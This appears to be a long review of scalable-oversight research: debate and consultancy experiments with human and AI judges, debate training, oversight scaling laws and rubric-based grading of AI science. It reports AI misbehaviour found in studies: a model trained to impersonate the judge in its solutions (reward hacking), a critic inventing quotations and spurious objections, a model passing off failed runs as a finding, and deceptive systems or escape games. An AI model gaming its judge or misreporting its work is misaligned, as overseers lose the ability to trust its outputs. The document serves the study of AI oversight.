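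The 16-point gain probably also overestimates the effect. Two other groups in the same study read the same kind of debate and answered again before a discussion. One improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is too consistent to be due to chance.

Those final scores are far below the 88% in Khan's experiment, and the lack of quotations may explain much of the gap. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side stated that Concorde entered passenger service in 1976. The other replied that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could not tell from the transcript which side was telling the truth. These arguments never reached something the judge could check, though the theory of debate assumes that they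 will.

The answer key is also less reliable than the ones based on stories, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA's publications, and no subject specialist verified them.

#### Related questions

A debate would be more valuable if it corrected a person's wider misunderstanding of the subject as well as the point in dispute. To test for this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same subject. For example, someone who read about the ban on supersonic flights might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

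Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. This is too little evidence to treat the result as a sign that the benefit carries over, as Carro and colleagues do. After correction for the number of tests, the second score was not statistically distinguishable from guessing (p = 1.0). The two questions were also different, so the second may just have been easier. Carro and colleagues point out that the final score was close to that of the main debate group, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points lower to 13 points higher.

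#### Votes and discussions

Combining several judges' votes gave the best human results. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028).

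The gain from voting is about as large as the theory of juries predicts. Individuals in the three pooled groups were right 58.6% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, almost exactly the simple vote's accuracy. At 65.3% accuracy, the share of accepted claims that are true in the batch of 1,000 would rise from 13% to 17%.

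Discussing the debate did not detectably improve people's scores. People who discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes scored 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Those who discussed it with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within what chance could produce.

Confidence was more useful as a filter. Across the main debate group and the group that later held human discussions, 61.3% of verdicts were right after the debate. Among people who rated their confidence at 85 or higher, 75% were right, but they made up only 28% of the total. A laboratory could provisionally accept those verdicts and send the remaining claims to specialists, although a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

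#### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges. The results were mixed when the judges were given no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
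| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open-weight model, were statistically significant. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by about 8 points, slightly more than debate did.

Unlike the human participants, most of these judges already knew the answers. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to adopt either the true or the false general view of each subject. Accuracy before the debate then dropped to around 50%. Debate raised it by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 7 for GPT-4o, with no significant change for the other three proprietary models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold the false view, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after it read the debate. Carro and colleagues also told the models to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough,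 so some models may simply have followed one instruction over the other.

Voting barely helped panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, and expanding them from three to seven members made no significant difference. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, because a member in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer whether or not its own was right. Discussion improved accuracy from 58% to 64% on seven-member panels that mixed models from several companies. Those panels also had varied personas, so mixing the models may not have caused the improvement.

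### What debate has to beat

Every experiment described here compared debate with ordinary consultancy. That baseline is easy to beat because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer about half the time. In practice, an AI system argues for the answer it thinks best, which is usually right. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy.

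Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy, where the system picks its side. Suppose a system convinces the judge 70% of the time when it defends the truth and 60% of the time when it defends a falsehood. Under ordinary consultancy, the judge is right 70% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, or 55% overall. If the system instead chooses its side and is trained to be as convincing as possible, it will learn to choose the truth every time, provided the truth is always a little easier to defend and the system can tell. A user who took its answer would then always be right.

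The argument depends on the truth being easier to defend. Wherever a false answer is more convincing, the same training teaches the system to choose it. Khan objected that there is no reason to expect the truth to be easier to defend when there is only one adviser. A non-expert might find a proof that the square root of 3 is rational just as plausible as a proof that it is irrational, and accept whichever they were shown. In a debate, the judge sees both proofs and can accept only one, so much of the truth's advantage comes from comparing them.

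Assigning wrong answers also makes it easier to measure whether the protocol helps. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything scores 90%, so a high score doesn't show that the protocol helped. If the assigned answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, any information the judge gains is easy to see. One reply to *Open consultancy* suggested that the right comparison for open consultancy is "open" debate, in which the system also chooses the answer it expects to win with.

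In Rahman's published breakdown, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. At those rates, consultancy would have at least matched debate's 70.1% if the consultant had chosen its own answers and been right more than about 70% of the time. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, consultancy would have scored 79%, while a judge who accepted every answer would have scored 90%. These estimates assume that judges would react to a self-chosen answer as they did to an assigned one. Recchia's experiments suggest that judges would defer even more if they knew the model was usually right.

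A laboratory that wants to keep false claims out might still prefer debate. Of 1,000 answers from the system that is right 90% of the time, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If the laboratory kept only the answers the judge accepted, consultancy would leave about 755 right and 63 wrong, and debate about 631 right and 30 wrong. Debate would remove the most errors, but it would also discard about 269 right answers.

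Supporters of assigned wrong answers also argue that oversight has to work when the AI system is trying to mislead its judge. The dispute resurfaced in 2026, when Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested a cooperative form of debate against open consultancy in *When does debate help a weak judge*. In the comments, Julian Michael replied that scalable oversight needs adversarial tests, and that otherwise researchers are only trying out different ways of arranging models. Elasky and colleagues answered that they planned to test both cooperative and adversarial versions under training.

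The adversarial case matters because a model's track record comes from questions with known answers, and a model could be right on nearly all of those and still mislead people about claims nobody can check. Roger accepts part of this in a comment on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where he described open consultancy as a way to draw out what a model believes, which cannot catch the model's own mistakes. This seriously limits its use for scientific claims, because a sincere model can be wrong about an experiment nobody has run.

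Assigning wrong answers at random still tests judges against only a mild form of attack. The consultants in Rahman's experiment had to defend whichever answer they were given, even when the case for it was weak. A deceptive system could answer most questions truthfully and lie only where it had a convincing false argument.

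## Debate judged by weaker AI models

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most research on debate now uses an AI model as the judge. Training needs even more verdicts than testing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that an AI agent's single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which no person could grade quickly. They expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to judge the training of the next, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

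If they are right, a weak AI judge is a realistic model of future oversight. It is a more doubtful stand-in for a person. Using it this way assumes that the gap between a small model and a large one resembles the gap between a person and an AI system. But two models have usually learned from much the same text, so the judge may share both the debaters' knowledge and their mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that debates that helped people had mixed effects on AI judges.

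### Judges without the text and judges without the ability

The largest early test was a 2024 Google DeepMind experiment, reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. It used about 5 million calls to AI models and covered 128 questions from each of nine sets, with each question reduced to two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. These models are now far out of date, but the comparisons between tasks are still informative.

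Three of the nine sets gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, five had no such text, and the ninth used questions with images. GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, appeared both with and without a text. In the version without one, the debaters and judge saw only the question and the two answers. In the other, the debaters could also read and quote from an expert's written explanation of the correct answer, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine.

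Debate beat ordinary consultancy on both kinds of task. The experimenters also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone, which was a harder test. For this comparison, they pooled the datasets within each kind of task, including GPQA.

| Judge | Debate compared with judge alone, hidden text | Debate compared with judge alone, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
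| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, a confirmed quotation could supply the fact the judge was missing. Every judge did better still when it read the text itself, so the debate lost some of the information. Without a hidden text, the judge already had everything the debaters had, so the debaters could offer only reasoning, which helped only if the judge could follow it.

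The experimenters read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, had decided wrongly. Half were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error of its own, although the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument. A non-expert judging a dispute between chemists could fail in the same way.

The experiment also covered open consultancy, in which the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time on questions without a hidden text. Judges found the consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at catching wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

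### Proposer, critic and judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models on tasks with no hidden text. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic says whether it agrees and explains why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. When the judges worked alone, their solve rates on these problems were 8.5 to 50 percentage points lower than the proposers'. *When does debate help a weak judge* later added competition mathematics.

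The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones. A perfect judge scores 1. If 61% of a proposer's solutions were correct, a judge that endorsed all of them would be 61% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate | Accuracy change, debate against consultancy (points) |
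|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
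| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

Debate beat open consultancy in five of the eight comparisons. The three accuracy changes below 2 points could be due to chance. Julian Michael objected that macro-F1 may overstate debate's advantage, because consultancy makes judges agree more often and the measure penalises lopsided verdicts. The accuracy figures partly support this. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, debate still improved accuracy, but only by 2.5 points, compared with a gain of 0.155 in macro-F1.

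In the "solution only" column, a tougher baseline, the judge reads the proposed solution without any argument for it. Debate clearly beat this baseline in four comparisons. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone as with a debate, so the critic had only undone the harm of one-sided advocacy. The smallest judge did best on mathematics when it was given no arguments.

Where debate helped in the original experiments on code and puzzles, it mainly reduced how often the judge endorsed wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. A fall of that size matters when most claims are false. Suppose a judge accepts 80 of the 100 true claims in the earlier batch of 1,000, and 30% of the 900 false ones. About 23% of the accepted claims are then true. If the judge accepted only 20% of the false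 claims, 31% would be true.

#### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones; being better at solving the problems isn't enough. The judge must also treat the criticism as a claim to check. If the critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge should trace the program on that input instead of just noting that the critic disagreed.

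In the two pairings on code where debate made no difference, neither condition held. The critic and judge were about equally good at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge did much less checking after a critic had given its assessment. The original experiment had only five pairings, so the two conditions are a plausible hypothesis rather than an established rule, and the data cannot show which matters more.

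Later figures cast some doubt on the second condition. The larger Qwen pair gained a lot from debate on code, but its judge's recall (roughly, how often it reached the right verdict) was 0.875 when the critic was right and only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make most of their mistakes on hard problems, which would explain part of the drop. But *When does debate help a weak judge* concedes that much of the benefit probably comes from the judge accepting a good critic's verdict without scrutiny. A judge that copies its critic cannot be more reliable than the critic, and someone would still have to establish how reliable the critic is.

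A solution and a single critique worked about as well as a full debate, just as cutting the rounds from three to one had made no significant difference in 2024. In theory, long debates help by narrowing a large dispute down to one small fact, but these problems may have been too small to need that. If so, the experiments provide good evidence about the value of a critic but little about the value of debate for a claim that rests on many facts.

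Very weak judges may need an alternative to debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models worked through their disagreement together, step by step, and the judge read the result. With one pair of models, this method outperformed debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did 3 to 4% worse than debate for stronger ones.

### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments have tested it only on models that had already finished training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was an early exception. Training models to win debates about a text hidden from the judges made AI judges more accurate. Training consultants to persuade did not.

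*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, tests whether debate can prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task well. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model wrote solutions as Alice and criticised them as Bob. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she scored 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

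In a comparison run without Bob, the judge scored Alice's solutions directly. Her scores kept rising, but her accuracy peaked early and then fell. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

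With Bob included, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

#### What 45% of the gap means

The team also trained a model directly on the correct answers, as an approximate upper limit. The best accuracy on problems held back from training was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 percentage points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, or 45%, which researchers call the performance gap recovered. This measure can make a small improvement sound large, since it would still be 45% if every score were 20 points lower.

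In another respect, the figure understates the benefit, because it compares each method at its peak accuracy. In the run without Bob, only someone with the correct answers would know when to stop training. A developer who lacked those answers would probably train for too long and end up with a model well below 72.6%. Kenton and colleagues consider stable accuracy more important than a higher peak, and for claims that nobody can check, they are surely right.

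#### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. The judge favoured long answers, and Bob also had the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he wrote. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team fixed the problem by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

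Even then, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for a supposedly catastrophic flaw. He sometimes quibbled about the wording of a problem. The team had instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned during training to attack them anyway.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate this because they would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. The 150-word limit that keeps Bob from fooling the judge is a more serious problem, because he may need more words than that to explain a subtle error in a scientific argument. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

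In another experiment that bears directly on scarce expertise, they used the correct answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the truth about Alice's solution. Bob improved only slowly, although in a separate run he learned to classify solutions accurately. Evidently, a system can learn to recognise the truth much faster than it learns to convince a weaker judge of it.

The team also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Alice then learned to fool it sooner. Letting her reply to Bob's critique made up for much of the judge's lost ability, and her accuracy nearly matched what it was with the standard judge and no reply. This is some evidence that longer debates help weak judges during training, though the quality of the exchanges was poor, with Bob inventing quotations and Alice answering in capitals.

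#### Does the critic have to learn too?

In 2026, Wells and others trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why Wells and others weakened it by limiting how long it could reason.

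As a less expensive substitute for training, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the solver and the critic each kept their most successful attempts. On programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval lowered accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the best critiques had no measurable benefit over using ordinary ones.

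Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that using a critic that did not learn alongside Alice gave no better results than using the judge alone. One possible explanation is that a fixed critic is good enough until the proposer learns to get round it. Picking the best of 10 or 20 attempts applies far less pressure than a long training run, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that this may be why it saw no benefit. Its main results also come from only 28 problems. An ordinary critic may well be enough for a laboratory that wants to check a finished claim, but a developer who trains on the verdicts probably needs one that keeps learning.

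### When the gap in ability widens

Future judges may be much further behind the systems they oversee than Flash Lite is behind Flash. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as that gap grows. They had many pairs of models play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to stop a stronger opponent. The games were debate, the party game Mafia, a search for a hidden malicious function in a program, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape its developer.

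Engels and colleagues measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A player rated *D* points below its opponent in a game wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), which is 9% for a gap of 400 points. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game, so they plotted each model's rating in each role against its general rating and used the fitted lines to predict how unequal players would fare.

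They also allowed for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If two steps each have an 80% chance of success, both succeed only 64% of the time. With the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the malicious code and 9.4% for the escape game. All four estimates were lower when the overseen system was stronger.

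Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but not noticeably better at defeating a judge. This result is encouraging, although a judge who guessed would also be right about half the time. The estimate also comes from questions about common misconceptions rather than research. Engels and colleagues assume that both debaters try to win, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

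### Whether judge accuracy is the right measure

Most experiments so far measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure. In their hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score higher than many debates even though it provides no oversight.

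A proposed alternative, the *agent score difference*, measures how much a system gains by telling the truth. It equals log p(true) − log p(false), where p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer after a system has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after a system has argued for that. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so a system scores higher by being honest. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero and a dishonest system scores as well as an honest one.

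In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate had the highest score difference of the protocols compared. Consultancy did worse than having the judge ignore the AI system, apparently because the system could persuade the judge in conversation.

The measure is well suited to training, where it matters which behaviour the judge rewards. It is less useful to a laboratory that needs to know how likely a particular claim is to be true. A protocol could reward honesty on average and still accept many false claims, especially if most of the claims it received were false. Measuring the score difference also requires models that can lie convincingly when told to and experimenters who know the correct answers. Training experiments like the one at Google DeepMind avoid the need for models that lie on instruction, because they train a model under the protocol's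 incentives and measure the result, but they still require known answers.

### From answer keys to open claims

Kenton and colleagues could tell that their comparison run had gone wrong only because they had an answer key. A developer training a model on open scientific questions would see only the judge's scores, which rose throughout that run. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking, before using a critic, that it classifies solutions better than the judge does. That check also requires known answers, so nobody can run it on the claims that matter.

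*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the problem for AI systems that research AI safety, and its argument applies to other research that is hard to grade. Developers can train a model on tasks they can grade and hope that it does equally well on tasks they can't. This works only if performance on the two kinds of task is correlated and stays correlated once the model is in use. Measuring that correlation requires grading both kinds, which the developers can't do.

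In a programming problem, the critic can name an input on which the code fails, and the judge can trace what happens. An error in a statistical analysis is often similar, because the critic can point to the line where it occurs. The results could plausibly carry over to such claims if the judge has the skill to follow the criticism. But the critic may know no more than the judge about whether an untested protein binds to its target, in which case the first of Elasky's conditions fails, however good the critic is at code.

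Many claims lie between these cases and depend on judgement, such as how much an experiment in mice says about people. Splitting a claim into parts helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that experts may disagree about the parts too. The judge then has to combine the parts. Ten studies supporting the same conclusion are much weaker evidence if they all rely on one doubtful assumption, and the paper argues that existing protocols don't handle such connections well.

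In one respect, mathematics was a harder test than judging a scientific paper. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge only whether the final answer was right, so even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have to solve the problem itself. A judge of a scientific paper can reject an argument for a serious flaw without knowing the true answer. But a persuasive false argument in a field without clear-cut answers may be harder to recognise than a false step in algebra.

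Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest extending the research to less clear-cut tasks by training small models and using a much stronger model's verdicts in place of an answer key. This would reveal failures that the strong model can detect but miss errors that all the models share. It would also score results against an AI system's opinion when the experiment requires the correct answer.

Research that finished after the models' training data ended is a better source of answers, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes using it as a test. Experimenters could have two systems debate what a recent experiment found, ask a weaker judge to decide, and compare the verdict with the published result. The models could not have memorised the outcome, and the laboratory work is already paid for. The sample would still be selective, because scientists mostly run experiments that are affordable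 and seem worthwhile, and journals don't publish every result. A judge that does well on those claims might still do badly on claims nobody has chosen to test.

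## Rubrics, critics and automated reviewers

An expert who can't read every claim can still use a few hours to help check many of them. The expert might write a rubric, a list of specific criteria that someone else uses to grade answers. A critic might mark the suspect steps in a long argument so that the expert reads only those. An AI reviewer might screen all the claims and pass on only those that seem worth an expert's time. In each case a less knowledgeable grader makes part of the judgement, so the grader's mistakes matter as much as the hours saved.

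### Splitting a research task into points

OpenAI released FrontierScience in December 2025 to test AI models on difficult science questions, including open-ended ones. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 60 public research tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Researchers wrote them to resemble problems that would take a specialist at least three to five hours. For each task, they wrote a full solution and a rubric worth ten points, which at least two other experts reviewed. An answer passes if it earns at least seven points.

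One chemistry task asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule, nickel phthalocyanine, alters its properties. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) prints six of the rubric's items alongside an AI-written response. One item gives a full point for explaining that the usual synthesis forms all the nitrogen bridges at once, which gives chemists little control over them. It gives half a point for mentioning limitations without that detail, and nothing for omitting them or getting them wrong. The response is fluent and well organised, but it earned only 2.5 of the six points. It got full credit on the synthesis item, half credit on three items about spectra and electrochemistry, and nothing on two items about how the molecules form and react.

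A non-expert who read the response without the rubric would have had little reason to mark it down. With the rubric, the grader mostly has to compare the response with a written description, which requires much less knowledge of chemistry than judging it without one. OpenAI uses GPT-5 as the grader because having an expert grade every response would take too long. Wang and colleagues report that model and human graders did not differ meaningfully when they used the rubric.

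However, a rubric covers only what its author thought to include. The sample response also states that electron-donating groups lower the energy of the molecule's lowest unoccupied orbital, when they normally raise it. None of the six printed items covers this, so a grader who followed them closely could miss it.

GPT-5.2 scored highest on the research tasks at launch. It passed 25% of them, compared with 77% of a separate set of olympiad-style questions with short answers. Letting it reason for longer raised its research score from 18% to 25%. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists a newer score of 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark, the only model on its table. Wang and colleagues did not test human experts, so nobody knows what a good specialist would score. They also discarded or rewrote tasks on which OpenAI's models did well, which probably lowered those models' scores relative to others.

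The pass mark is another weakness if the aim is to certify claims. An answer can lose three points and still pass, and the rubric's author has to decide in advance how many points each mistake loses. In an argument where every step is necessary, a mistake that loses only one point might make the conclusion false.

### Hand grading at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI uses a stricter standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the results on the criteria they would apply to an employee's work. A model had to meet every criterion before they would consider handing it the task.

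In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. That is close to FrontierScience's pass mark, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task if a person had submitted it. Hong and colleagues add that 65% of the criteria may represent much less than 65% of the difficulty, because models may mostly meet the easier criteria. For example, the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

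A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including two newer ones. It found that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

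On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings. One failure in the October tests would be particularly hard to catch from a finished paper. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A grader who checked only that the report stated a clear finding and supported it with data, without asking why the runs had failed, might well have given it credit.

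Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem whenever AI models grade AI-written science. For example, GPT-5 graded FrontierScience and also took the test, tying with GPT-5.2 for first place and beating the newer GPT-5.1, which Wang and colleagues call surprising. Favouritism may not explain the result, since detailed rubric items leave less room for it than an overall impression does. But a grader from another company would have made the result easier to trust.

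### Grading work when nobody knows the answer

The experts who wrote FrontierScience's rubrics had already solved the problems. Nobody has a solution to draw on when judging a new scientific claim, but an expert can often say in advance what convincing work would have to contain.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Into the Unknown* with ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions for success. One follow-up adapts a quantum simulation method to chips on which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. Nobody knows how accurate the adapted method can be, but the scientist who proposed it can require a paper to measure the accuracy and the extra resources needed. Other conditions concern honesty, such as a requirement that every reported number be traceable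 to a log. An AI agent drafted the rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits.

Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems. An AI judge running on GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 papers in about 63 hours, or 28 minutes per paper, and found that none met every condition.

Lee and colleagues then compared the AI judge's assessments with the scientists' own. Each scientist read three AI-written follow-ups to their own paper, without knowing which models had written them, and commented on three questions. Lee and colleagues split the comments into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and, if it did, whether the AI judge had reached the same verdict.

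| What the scientist assessed | Number of criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered | Covered and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The perfect score in the top row is weak evidence that the AI judge would recognise a successful paper. None of the papers met the full standard, so a judge that failed every paper might have agreed with the scientists just as often.

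The result for major weaknesses is more informative, because the scientists raised these after reading the papers and the rubrics were not designed to predict them. On quality and impact, the judge shared only about half of the scientists' criticisms. For example, one scientist complained that a materials paper summarised earlier work without showing how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this point, and the judge gave high ratings on both because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist agreed that the comparisons were there but thought they did not explain why the method was designed as it was. Lee and colleagues conclude that judgements like this still need an expert.

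These figures also don't measure how often the judge objected to something a scientist would have considered sound, only how many of the scientists' criticisms it shared.

Another limit is that a rubric saves time only if it is used to grade many answers. If an expert needs ten hours to write a rubric and two to read a paper, the rubric starts saving time with the sixth paper. Rubrics therefore suit a company testing many models on one problem, but a journal usually receives only one paper on each new claim. A general rubric would avoid the need to write a new one for each claim. *K-Bench* (2026) uses the same 0 to 10 scales for many kinds of scientific work, and a score of 8 means that a specialist would accept the work with minor edits. But the grader then has to know what a specialist would accept, and that knowledge is scarce.

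### Pointing the expert to the error

A critic could help even with a single paper. If it finds the faulty step in a long argument, an expert may be able to confirm the error in minutes. Some evidence suggests that critiques help people on simpler tasks. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts with AI-written critiques than without them. But unlike checking a summary against its source, which most people can do, checking a critique of a surgical argument takes training.

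The critic has to locate an error correctly as well as detect it. If it rejects a flawed paper but blames the wrong step, the expert may check that step, find nothing wrong and approve the paper. Most oversight experiments can't reveal this failure, because they record only whether the judge's verdict was right.

The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, offers five datasets in which the errors are known. In the medical set, clinicians described the errors in AI-written answers to hard exam questions. The science set pairs correct solutions to GPQA Diamond questions with flawed ones written by experts, and the mathematics set contains correct and flawed AI-written solutions. In the programming set, experts explained what was wrong with AI-written arguments about whether a program worked. In the last set, which covers law, surgery and Lojban (the invented language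 from Recchia's earlier experiments), experts annotated solutions sentence by sentence.

Models had to classify each solution or sentence as flawed or not, and describe any error. Another AI model then checked whether the description matched the expert's. The table shows how often the best model identified the known error.

| Material | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
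| Arguments about code | 77% | 60% (expert) |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40% | 26% (expert) |
| Law, by sentence | 82% | 59% (expert) |
| Lojban, by sentence | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Surgery, by sentence | 82% | 85% (vote of three clinicians) |
| Graduate-level science | 69% | 79% (o3 shown the correct solution) |
| Mathematics | 87% | 91% (o3 shown the correct solution) |

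Human experts did better only in surgery, and the three-point difference could easily be chance. On the easier task of marking sentences as correct or flawed, experts were slightly ahead in law, surgery and Lojban, but the margins were too small to mean much. In Lojban, o3 was the only model that kept up with the expert. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

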